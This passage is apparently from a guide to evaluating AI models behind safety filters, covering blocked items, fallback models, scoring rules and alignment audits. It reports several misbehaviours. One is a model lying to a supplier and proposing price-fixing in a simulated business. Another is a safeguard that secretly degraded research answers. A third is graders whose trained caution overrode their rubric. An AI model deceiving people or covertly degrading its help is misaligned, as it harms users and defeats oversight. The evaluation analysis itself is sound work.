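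HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, two other common frameworks, may not work like Inspect, and a framework's code can determine whether a run's results are kept. In April, a contributor to lmms-eval, an offshoot of lm-evaluation-harness (*lm-eval 0.4.12*), reported that a single missing response could crash the scoring step and discard the entire run, even if 99 of 100 items had succeeded (dankit, 2026). The missing responses came from models that ran out of tokens while reasoning. The proposed fix replaces them with empty strings, which would save the run, but blocked and cut-off answers could then look the same unless the log also kept the stop reason.

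A short test with a fake model will show how any framework handles blocked responses. The evaluator writes a small program that imitates the provider's API and returns a normal answer, an empty block with status 200, a partial answer that ends in a block, a 400 error, and an empty reply with a normal finish reason. The evaluator then runs five items through the framework and checks the status and score it saved for each. The test takes an hour or two and is worth repeating after every update to the framework.

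### Blocks in the middle of a long task

Filters check an agent's work repeatedly as it opens files and runs commands. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested this with 10,552 attempts at tasks in biology, drug development and biosecurity. Fable answered only 7 of the 100 tasks on one drug-development benchmark, and none of the long tasks got past the filters.

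On the biosecurity benchmarks, most blocks came almost immediately, which suggests that a filter had reacted to the question itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work. The median attempt in this group had produced about 1,900 output tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these attempts, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for single-cell data. LatchBio infers that the model was looking at the raw data shortly before the block. The timing makes this plausible, though it doesn't show which text the filter reacted to.

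Long tasks give a filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly blocks 2% of steps, independently. A task with 10 steps then has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block, and one with 100 steps has an 87% chance. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent usually keeps reading the same material. But a low error rate on single requests can still stop many long tasks.

Blocking also varied by topic. LatchBio found that the filters nearly always blocked work on pathogens, blocked some work on how human genetic variants affect responses to drugs, and never blocked tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. The remaining items therefore represent some parts of biology much better than others.

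The choice of harness had a large effect. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, the blocked share was 49.3% when Fable ran in an agent program called Pi, but 16.8% when it ran in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 had a higher blocked share in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. LatchBio doesn't explain the difference. The instructions and tool descriptions that each program adds may contribute, since the filters read those too. Until someone tests this, a block rate describes a model in the particular harness used.

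When fallback is on, the model can change partway through a task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, where the filters affected about 35% of tasks. The evaluators used the log events to separate the tasks Fable had done alone from those Opus had done partly or entirely. In a system with several agents, a block moves only the affected agent to the fallback model, so evaluators have to record which model handled each call.

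The log should also record how many steps the agent completed before the block, which will help a reviewer find grading errors. A grader that inspects files may score a half-written result as finished work, or mark a correct analysis as wrong because the agent was blocked before it could save its answer.

### The invisible safeguard of June 2026

All the cases so far left some trace that an evaluator could find, but Fable 5 launched on June 9 with one safeguard designed to leave none. It targeted requests about building frontier language models, such as work on the systems that train them or AI chip design, because Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers' work on powerful AI.

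Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the relevant passage from the first version of the system card. It stated that users would not see this safeguard and that Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead "limit effectiveness" through methods such as these:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
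- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have altered about 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be. The safeguard could have affected nearly every item in a benchmark on training language models.

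Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to protect Anthropic's goals. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who called it "shockingly hostile and a terrible look" to degrade research help without telling the user. Engadget also reported that Fable was quietly sending requests to a weaker model and that the documentation did not mention the restriction, but the passage Willison quoted contradicts both points. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but it did not tell users when the safeguard affected their requests.

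Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. In its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing for ways around it. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic had hoped it would allow a quick launch with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for the block. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

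Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a safeguard is harder to evade when an attacker can't tell whether it has been triggered. But evaluators can't tell either, because all three methods work on the provider's side and the evaluator receives only the finished response. That response would have come from Fable 5, with the correct model name, a normal stop reason and plausible text. Even a complete record of requests and replies would not have shown whether Fable was bad at a task or Anthropic had degraded its performance.

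The best test would have been to give the same tasks to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, but Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected partners. An evaluator would also have needed nearly 400 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 60% to 50%. If Fable had done worse than an older model only on AI development, that could have raised suspicion, but an ordinary weakness in that subject would have looked much the same.

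Anyone with Fable 5 scores on AI development from before the change should rerun those tests and keep a copy of the system card that was current at the time of the test. Anthropic revised the card on June 11, and its main description no longer explains how the first safeguard worked, although the changelog and a section on model welfare still mention it.

### What to record for every item

Before the run, the evaluator should write a rule that determines the outcome in the last row from the other fields. Otherwise it's tempting to call an inconvenient block a technical failure and run the item again.

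| Field | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Item, attempt number and date | Filters change, and retries can turn a block into an answer |
| App, API or tool, with its version and settings | Each handles blocks and fallbacks differently |
| Everything sent to the model, including system prompt, tool descriptions and files | Any of these can trigger a filter |
| Requested model, and the model that answered each turn | A task can change models partway through |
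| Status code, stop reason and filter category | A block can arrive as a successful response |
| Raw response, before any program cleans or parses it | Default answers and empty strings can hide a block |
| Output tokens, reasoning tokens and steps completed | These help to separate blocks from cut-offs and show how far an agent got |
| Grader's model, stop reason and raw response | A filter can block the grader too |
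| Outcome: answered, refused, blocked, answered by fallback, or technical failure | Scoring rules treat these differently |

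## Scoring items the model did not answer

After using a log to identify the items the filter blocked, the evaluator still has to decide how to score them. Claude Fable 5 ranked second on a science test under one reasonable scoring rule and 94th on the same test under another.

### Four rules for blocked items

Evaluators mostly use one of four rules to score items the named model did not answer. In the table, c is coverage, the share of items that the named model answered itself, and a is its accuracy on those items.

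| Rule | Score | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Count blocked items as wrong | c × a | The product with fallback off |
| Leave blocked items out | a | The model on the items that got past the filter |
| Credit the fallback | c × a, plus the share of all items that the fallback got right | The product with fallback on |
| Report a range | c × a to c × a + (1 − c) | Every score the model could have had without the filter |

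Counting every blocked item as wrong gives the lowest possible score, and counting every one as right gives the highest. The difference is always 1 − c, the fraction of items blocked. The model's score is therefore uncertain by 5 points if a filter blocks 5% of items, and by 50 points if it blocks half.

The scoring rules give the most divergent results when the filter blocks every item. The cyber filter blocks ProgramBench's core task, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5 on that benchmark. Counting blocks as wrong would give Fable zero. Leaving them out would give no score, because no items remain. Crediting the fallback would give the score of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic puts at 79% to 88%, depending on how many sessions the model gets. The range would run from 0% to 100%. Anthropic reports 84% to 93% for the unfiltered Mythos model and no score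 for Fable. That was the right choice, because any score for Fable would have described either the filter or Opus.

People can also game these rules. If blocks count as wrong, a developer can raise its score by tuning the filter to recognize the benchmark and let it through, which doesn't help customers. A competitor can lower that score by filling a test with harmless questions that the filter is likely to block, such as ones about viruses and passwords. Some benchmarks count missing answers as wrong automatically. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes grading code that gives zero to any attempt with no output, so an agent that refuses still gets a score.

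Leaving blocked items out inflates a model's score when its filter blocks hard questions. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a filter blocks 20 of the 30 it would get wrong. Leaving out those 20 raises its score from 70% to 87.5%. Publishing the coverage next to the score makes this inflation easy to spot. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* states the condition in its title. It reports that Fable 5.1 avoided many reasoning errors that Opus 5 made on LatchBio's biology tasks, but it also advises users to turn on a fallback because the filters blocked so many of the tasks.

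Counting the fallback's answers gives one model credit for another's work. A developer could combine a weak model, an oversensitive filter and a strong fallback, and publish the result under the weak model's name. Reporting a range of scores is harder to game, although a developer can still advertise only the top of it. Heavy blocking also makes it harder to show that a model is worse than its rivals, because the resulting wide range will include most of their scores.

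### Independent tests of Fable 5

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, counted the fallback model's answers toward Fable 5's score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the fallback, Opus 4.8, answered roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Most of the tasks it answered were science questions. Fable 5's blended score was 64.9, the highest of any model and 3.5% above Opus 4.8's own score.

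If the index were a plain average over tasks, replacing Opus's answers with Fable's own could move the score by at most 8 points in either direction. The comparison with Opus is more certain than that range suggests, because both products return an answer from Opus 4.8 on the diverted tasks. Fable must therefore have earned almost all of its lead on the other 92%. But the blended score doesn't show whether Fable is better than Opus at the science questions that the filter diverted.

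Vals AI, a company that tests models on public and private benchmarks, scored Claude Fable 5 under two rules. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned on fallback to Opus 4.8 because the API blocked so many requests, especially about biology and cybersecurity. The first rule scored the fallback answers normally, and the second counted them as failures. Under the second rule, the overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable's rank fell from second to 94th. A biologist who looked only at the index would have underestimated the effect of blocking.

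The two GPQA scores are enough to estimate how well Fable did on the questions it answered. Correct answers from Opus account for the 37.6-point difference between the two scores, and 6.8% of all the answers were wrong. The filter therefore diverted between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, depending on which model made the mistakes. Fable answered the rest and got between 89% and 100% of them right, so its 94th place was due to the number of blocks rather than weakness at science.

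Anthropic reports that the unfiltered Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, within a point of the score when the fallback model's answers are credited and nearly 40 points above the score when blocks are counted as wrong. Crediting the fallback worked well because GPQA has become easy for the best models. Anthropic calls the test saturated and plans to stop reporting it. On a harder test, a fallback model is a much worse substitute. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, so if a filter had sent a random half of the tasks to Opus 4.8, Fable's score would have dropped to about 21%.

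Even a few blocked tasks can decide a close comparison. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable led 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had excluded another 26 tasks, less than 3% of the total, which Opus finished and Fable refused. It did well to disclose this, because if those tasks count as zero for Fable, its average falls to 90.3 and Opus would probably be ahead.

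MemClaw's *PeerRank · Run “Mondial”* (2026) describes a similar reversal on a smaller test. Four of Fable's 80 answers came back empty, and the judges gave them about 1 out of 10. MemClaw calculates that without those answers Fable would have ranked first, with an average of about 8.8. It assumes that a safety filter caused the empty replies. If they were technical failures, the fair solution would have been to rerun the four questions.

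### A split that doesn't add up

On Agents' Last Exam, a task could switch from Fable to Opus partway through. Sun and colleagues report a single pass rate for Fable 5 of 22.0% on the 152 public tasks, regardless of which model did the work. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives separate figures. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. On tasks where the filter diverted some or all of the work to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. If the filters affected about 35% of the tasks, as the article also reports, these figures don't combine to give 22.0%:

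0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

For the overall rate to be 22.0%, the diverted share would have to be about 15%. Neither source explains the difference. One possible cause is that Sun and colleagues ran some tasks several times and averaged the results, while the split may come from a single run. Another is that the 35% counts every task on which a filter fired, including some that the evaluators left out of the 17.6%. One percentage point is one or two tasks out of 152, so a small inconsistency in counting could produce a large error in the implied share. The overall 22.0% is reliable, but the split is not reliable enough to estimate how much the filter lowered the score.

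The split can still help show whether the diverted tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable did alone and 24.0% of all the tasks, so it must have passed about 24% or 25% of the diverted ones. For GPT-5.5, at least, the diverted tasks were no harder than the rest. This suggests that Fable's pass rate was lower on them because it handed the work to Opus, not because of the tasks themselves. The evidence is weak, though, because if the filter diverted 35% of the tasks, the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% amounts to fewer than three tasks.

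The benchmark has also changed since June. Snorkel AI, which helped fund it, lists a version 1.1 with 122 tasks, so newer scores aren't directly comparable with these.

### SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench for Fable 5.1

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to apply all four rules to two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SRE Bench. SRE Bench covers site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and published the number of runs in which either one helped. The other counts below follow from the two published scores.

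| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 267 | 262 |
| Runs that used a fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Solved by Fable 5.1 alone | 211 of 244 | 28 of 67 |
| Solved with a fallback | 16 of 23 | 32 of 195 |
| **Score: fallback credited** | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| **Score: blocks counted as wrong** | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| **Score: blocks left out** | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| **Score: range for Fable alone** | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

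On Terminal-Bench, a reader who picks the wrong scoring rule will be off by a few points. On SRE Bench, leaving out the blocked runs gives a score almost four times as high as counting them as wrong. Vals AI attaches a margin of ±2.6 points to the 22.9%, but that margin covers only chance variation in the score. It doesn't cover the uncertainty from the 195 runs that Fable did not finish alone, which leave a 74-point range of possible scores for Fable alone.

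Fable solved 42% of the 67 tasks it did alone, while runs with a fallback solved 16% of the other 195. The Opus models may be much worse at this kind of work, but the filter may also have blocked the harder tasks, or the change of model partway through may have caused failures. Vals AI could separate these explanations by running Opus 5 alone on all the tasks. If Opus 5 also solved about 42% of the first group and 16% of the second, the difference would come from the tasks. If it solved the same share of both groups, the tasks would be about equally hard, and Fable would probably be the stronger model.

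Evaluators can narrow the range of possible scores, here 11% to 85%, by making and stating two assumptions. If Fable would have solved at least as many of the 195 blocked tasks as the runs with a fallback did, its score would be at least 60 of 262, or 23%. If the blocked tasks were no easier for Fable than the ones it did alone, its score would be at most 42%. The first assumption is fairly safe if Fable 5.1 is the stronger model overall. The second is a guess, since filters react to security-related content, which does not necessarily make a task harder.

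The 42% is also subject to sampling error. With only 67 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 54%, and this does not account for any differences between those tasks and the others.

Scores on Vals AI's two legal benchmarks changed much less. Counting fallback runs as failures lowered Legal Research Bench from 55.29% to 54.33% and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark from 6.67% to 5.83%. The second drop was still about an eighth of the original score. When a model solves very few tasks, losing even one or two to a filter can remove a large share of its score.

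### How much a diverted trial costs

Comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model gives a direct estimate of how much the filter lowers its score. In June, Anthropic made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, running 89 tasks five times each (445 trials) at the same effort setting. The unfiltered Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, the filtered Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials (about 93), a filter fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

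Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, they should do equally well on average in trials that no filter interrupts. The diverted trials then have to account for the whole difference:

(88.0 − 84.3) / 0.209 = 17.7 percentage points per diverted trial

In other words, the filter seems to have turned about 16 of the 93 diverted trials from successes into failures.

This is more than one would expect from the overall scores. Mythos beat Opus by 5.3 points on the full test, so if the diverted trials had been typical, sending 20.9% of all trials to Opus would have lowered the score by about 1.1 points, not 3.7. Perhaps the filter tends to flag tasks where Mythos has an unusually large advantage, such as security tasks. Opus may also do worse when it takes over another model's unfinished work than when it starts from the beginning.

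Chance could also explain much of the difference. The same section of Anthropic's report gives a rough measure of how much scores vary by chance. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, measured GPT-5.5 at 81%, while Anthropic measured it at 83% with the same harness and effort setting. If the gap between Fable and Mythos could also be off by two points, the true loss would be between 1.7 and 5.7 points, or between 8 and 27 points per diverted trial.

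A more cautious calculation treats all 445 trials in each run as independent. It gives a 95% margin of about 4.5 points on the gap, so the data would be consistent with no loss. That margin is probably too wide, because both versions attempted the same 89 tasks and task difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The filter very likely lowered the score, but 17.7 points is only a rough estimate. Anthropic could improve the estimate by publishing separate results for tasks where a filter fired and tasks where none did.

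Other evaluation choices can affect a score as much as the filter does. Vals AI also tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and got 80.52%, almost four points below Anthropic's result for the same two models. Vals AI used the maximum effort setting and Anthropic used a lower one, and the harnesses may have differed too. An estimate of how much a filter changes a score should therefore compare filtered and unfiltered runs by the same team with otherwise identical settings.

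The share of diverted runs fell from 20.9% in Anthropic's June test to 8.6% in Vals AI's September test of Fable 5.1. This fits Anthropic's claim that its newer cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different setups.

### Why items are missing

Whether it is safe to leave blocked items out depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations.

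Data are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to the items or the answers, as when a server drops every fiftieth request. Leaving out those items makes the score a little less precise but does not bias it.

Data are "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the topic of each question. The name is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. For example, a filter might block 80% of biology questions and no history questions. The condition still holds if the blocked biology questions are, on average, as hard for the model as the biology questions it answered. The evaluator can then correct for the uneven blocking across topics.

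Data are missing not at random when whether an answer is missing depends on how well the model would have done, even after accounting for the recorded information. If a filter blocks the most technical biology questions and lets the simple ones through, the model's accuracy on the simple ones will overstate its accuracy on the full set. No calculation based on the answered questions alone can reveal or correct this error.

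Safety filters react to content, so the answers they block are seldom a random sample. Whether an answer is blocked may well also depend on how well it would have scored. Akter and colleagues suspected that Gemini Pro's translations were blocked more often when the model was less confident, in which case leaving them out would overstate the model's ability. On long tasks, leaving out blocked attempts can instead understate ability. In many of the biology attempts that LatchBio recorded as blocked partway, the model had already opened the data file, which an agent stuck on the instructions never does. If the data triggered the filter, leaving out the blocked attempts would remove some of the better ones and keep the worse ones in the average.

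Results from other models can give some evidence about which situation applies. If several models that can answer every question score about as well on the blocked ones as on the rest, leaving the blocked ones out is probably reasonable. GPT-5.5's results on Agents' Last Exam are a check of this kind. The check isn't conclusive, because a question may be easy for GPT-5.5 and hard for Fable.

### Reweighting by topic

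When the gaps depend only on topic, evaluators can correct for them by reweighting. They calculate the model's accuracy within each topic, then average these accuracies, weighting each topic by its share of the full test instead of its share of the answered items.

Suppose a test has 50 biology questions and 50 software questions. The model answers all the software questions and gets 45 right. A filter blocks 40 of the biology questions, and the model gets 5 of the other 10 right.

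| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave blocked items out | (45 + 5) / 60 | 83% |
| Reweight by topic | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% | 70% |
| Range | 50 / 100 to 90 / 100 | 50% to 90% |

The first method gives too high a score because it mostly measures performance on software questions. Reweighting restores biology to half of the test by effectively counting each answered biology question five times, once for itself and once for each of four blocked questions.

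Reweighting becomes unreliable as coverage of a topic approaches zero. If the filter blocks 49 of the 50 biology questions, the model's measured accuracy in biology can only be 0% or 100%, so the reweighted score is either 45% or 95%, depending on one answer. If the filter blocks all 50, biology has no measured accuracy, and the evaluator has to invent a figure or drop the topic. If the evaluator drops it, the score covers only software but is reported as the score for the full test.

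A larger test doesn't solve this. If the filter let through 10 of 500 biology questions, they would be the ones that looked least like biology to a classifier, so there is little reason to think they represent the other 490. The assumption behind reweighting is therefore least believable for the topics that need the largest correction.

Recent Claude models can leave so many questions unanswered that evaluators can't estimate their accuracy precisely. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions to Fable 5 ended in a refusal. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on a drug-development benchmark. If 5 of those 7 answers were correct, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be 29% to 96%. For topics like these, evaluators should report the range or say they have no score for the model.

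The choice of topics matters too. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* tested the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic re-released with added safeguards after suspending access. On Mercor's coding benchmark APEX-SWE, the average fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Almost all of the drop came from one of the two categories:

| Category | Original release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Integration (connecting software systems) | 61.33% | 59.33% |
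| Observability (debugging from system records) | 69.67% | 50.33% |

Mercor suggests that the re-released model struggles with diagnosing faults. If Anthropic changed only the safeguards, a better explanation is that the filter reacts to something in the records. These records can resemble what a security analyst or an attacker would examine. An evaluator who treated all of APEX-SWE as one topic, "coding", would miss this, and reweighting by that topic would not correct for it. Grouping items by what they contain, including attached files, is better than grouping them by the subject in the benchmark's title.

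### EnigmaForge

EnigmaForge, Eisner's benchmark of hidden logic puzzles, has nearly all of these problems. Fable 5.1 answered 14 of the 600 items, including some of the hardest puzzles, but the main table ranks models by their average over all 600, so Fable 5.1 comes last.

The last two columns below show Eisner's figures rescored under the other rules. The rescoring is based on the assumption that the main table counts each missing answer as zero, which is consistent with Fable 5.1's result.

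| Model | Items answered | Missing items counted as zero | Missing items left out | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 600 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 591 | 0.919 | 0.93 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 424 | 0.573 | 0.81 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 0.023 | 0.91 to 1.00 per item | 0.02 to 1.00 |

Fable 5 ranks 23rd in the main table, but at the top of its range it would rank first if the other scores stayed the same. Fable 5.1's range covers almost the whole scale, so the benchmark provides hardly any information about how good the model is at these puzzles. Its 14 answers show that it can solve some of them, including difficult ones, but not how often it would succeed.

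Comparison with a simple baseline is another sign that the low scores do not reflect ability. Eisner wrote a program that copies the facts stated directly in the documents and makes no inferences, and it scored 0.737. Fable 5 and Opus 5 both score below it in the main table but above it on the items they answered. When a leading model does worse than a program that only copies text, missing answers are a more likely cause than poor reasoning.

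Blocking also depended on how Eisner presented the puzzle. Each of the 120 groups of puzzles appeared in formal notation, as documents with a stated question, and as documents with no question. For Opus 5, the filter blocked every formal item and 56 of the other 480 items, or about 12%. The formal and prose versions contain the same logic, so neither the difficulty of a puzzle nor its solution can explain the difference.

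Reweighting can't fix this because Opus 5 answered no formal items, so its accuracy on that fifth of the benchmark is unknown. Using its prose results instead would mean assuming that it handles notation as well as it handles letters and receipts, which the benchmark was partly designed to test. Eisner compares presentations only within groups that have answers for both, so Opus 5's results allow no comparison with the formal version.

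The filters blocked 206 items for Fable 5 and 585 for Fable 5.1, although the share of diverted runs on Terminal-Bench fell between the two versions. They blocked none for Claude Haiku 4.5. A filter may therefore become less of a problem on one benchmark and more of a problem on another, so an evaluator needs to measure coverage again for every combination of model and test.

Eisner rightly treats the blocked results as lower bounds, but the main table mixes two scoring rules in the same row. Fable 5.1 has a task success rate of 1.7% and an "earned decisions" rate of 71.4%, where an earned decision is a correct action based on a fully solved puzzle. Both figures are consistent with the same ten successes, divided by 600 for the first rate and by 14 for the second.

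## Separating model behaviour from filter behaviour in alignment tests

An alignment test measures how a model tends to behave, such as whether it helps a criminal, deceives its user or breaks a rule to finish a task. A filter's block usually lowers the model's score on a capability test. On a misuse test, however, a grader may credit the model with good conduct because no harmful text reached the user, even though the model had no chance to show restraint.

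Suppose testers ask two models for help with 100 cyberattacks. The first has no filter and helps with 5 of them. The second would help with 60, but its filter blocks 97 of the requests, so users see at most 3 harmful responses. The second system looks safer, although its model is far more likely to help.

Blocks can also hide good behaviour, since the model might have declined the request anyway. In a long test, a block can end the scenario before the model reaches the decision being tested. For example, an agent repairing a server might find a colleague's password at step 20, but if a filter stops the task at step 5, evaluators won't learn whether the agent would have used it.

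### Two audits of the same weights

For the June release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share their weights, Anthropic ran one automated audit with the external filters off and a smaller one with them on. In both, an investigator model ran the model under test through scenarios, simulating the user and, where needed, tool results. A third model graded the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

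| | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Investigations per model | About 2,900 | About 440 |
| Scenarios | Misuse, chances to misbehave, and routine work | Attempts at misuse only |
| Investigator | Helpful-only Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 itself | Helpful-only Opus 4.8, limited to 50 actions |
| Openness to misuse | About the same as Opus 4.8 | Lower than Opus 4.8 |

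The first audit is evidence about the weights. Mythos 5 was about as open to misuse as Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview, and much less so than Sonnet 4.6. It was slightly worse than Mythos Preview at resisting requests for harmful help and at questioning claims of authority that it couldn't check. These results don't show what a Fable user could obtain. They also don't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because Anthropic wrote many of the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

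In the second audit, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 also ran behind their normal filters. Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than either, but requests to it fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the transcripts. Much of the behaviour attributed to Fable therefore came partly or wholly from Opus 4.8.

Fallback alone doesn't explain why Fable scored better than Opus, because Opus should answer diverted requests much as it answers direct ones. Fable may have been more careful than Opus in the conversations it handled alone. Changing models may also have disrupted attacks built up over several turns, or used up some of the investigator's 50 actions. Anthropic could help separate these explanations by reporting scores for conversations with and without a fallback, although those without one were probably the milder attempts.

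The second audit supports the claim that the Fable product of early June resisted this investigator better than Opus 4.8 did. It doesn't show that Fable's weights are safer. Subtracting one audit's scores from the other's wouldn't isolate the effect of the filters, because the scenarios, investigators and limits also differed. To isolate it, Anthropic would have to run the unfiltered Mythos 5 on the same 440 investigations under the same limits.

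A test run with filters on can still measure the model's own behaviour if no filter fires. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, and Anthropic reports that no part of the test triggered a fallback. Fable was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and it lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote. Readers can attribute this behaviour to Fable's weights because Anthropic counted the fallbacks and published the number.

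### The same model through an API and a website

Researchers usually test models through an API, while most people use an app or a website. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested whether the two give equally restricted answers. They wrote 100 statements and questions on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other sensitive topics such as violence and drugs. During one week in October 2025, they submitted each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the website. This gave them 400 responses, or 200 pairs to compare.

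Two of the researchers together judged which response in each pair was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or filtered. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs. The table shows how many of each product's 100 pairs they thought differed, and in which direction.

| Rater | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
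| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the raters judged the website stricter more often than they judged the API stricter, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the rater. The researchers saw a difference in only 14 of the 200 pairs. GPT-4o's ratings for Gemini split 18 to 9, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight if neither version were stricter. Claude's splits are far too uneven to attribute to chance, but Claude agreed with the researchers on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

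Lipphardt and colleagues also used a trained classifier that judged each response separately. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website responses as moderated, compared with 26% of its API responses. For Gemini, it labelled fewer website responses (78%) than API responses (89%) as moderated. The paper's conclusion that websites are consistently stricter is therefore too strong for Gemini.

The study doesn't show that a safety filter caused the differences. ChatGPT's website answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's were longer through the API, so the companies probably use different instructions or settings for each. The researchers also put their opening instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message on the website. They included no harmless questions, which would have shown whether one version was more cautious about everything. Evaluators who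 want to make claims about the website should still test it separately.

### Graders with filters of their own

Lipphardt and colleagues also wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader, so that they would have one from each company whose product they were testing. Google's API blocked every attempt for stated safety reasons. A filter that blocks only some transcripts is more dangerous than an obvious total block like this one, because the remaining grades still produce a normal-looking average.

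The most harmful transcripts should count most against a model, but they are also the most likely to trigger the grader's filter. Suppose a grader scores transcripts from 1 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful), and two models have 100 transcripts each. The seriously harmful transcripts score 8 and the rest score 1.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious transcripts | 10 | 4 |
| Average over all transcripts | 2.15 | 1.76 |
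| Serious transcripts blocked by the grader's filter | 8 | 1 |
| Average over graded transcripts | 1.64 | 1.70 |

Model A behaves worse but gets the better score. This could happen if most of A's serious transcripts involve biological weapons and most of B's involve fraud, which the filter tends to let through. A harness that fills in the minimum score for a missing grade would cause the same error. If we calculate a range instead, as for unanswered test items, A scores between 1.59 and 2.31 and B between 1.69 and 1.78, so the available grades aren't enough to tell which model is safer.

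Evaluators should count the ungraded transcripts for each model and have an authorized person read them. They can also run an open-weight grader on their own computers, with no external filter. If they change graders, they should regrade every transcript, because two graders can differ as much as GPT-4o and Claude did. Removing dangerous details might get a transcript past the filter, but the grader may need those details to judge how harmful the transcript was.

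The investigator can cause a similar problem. If it declines to write attacks, or a filter blocks them, the tested model faces an easier test and gets a better score. Anthropic used a helpful-only investigator partly because it expected that version to be especially good at drawing out misuse.

A grader without an external filter still has its own safety training, which can override the evaluator's instructions. Reynolds cites a 2026 experiment that gave graders altered definitions of safety. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed only 5% on average. They followed the definitions more than twice as well when the prompt presented the job as neutral classification. Rewriting a rubric to say that blocks don't count as good conduct may therefore have less effect than an evaluator expects. Using a program to separate out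 the blocks before grading is safer.

### Refusals as a measure of safety

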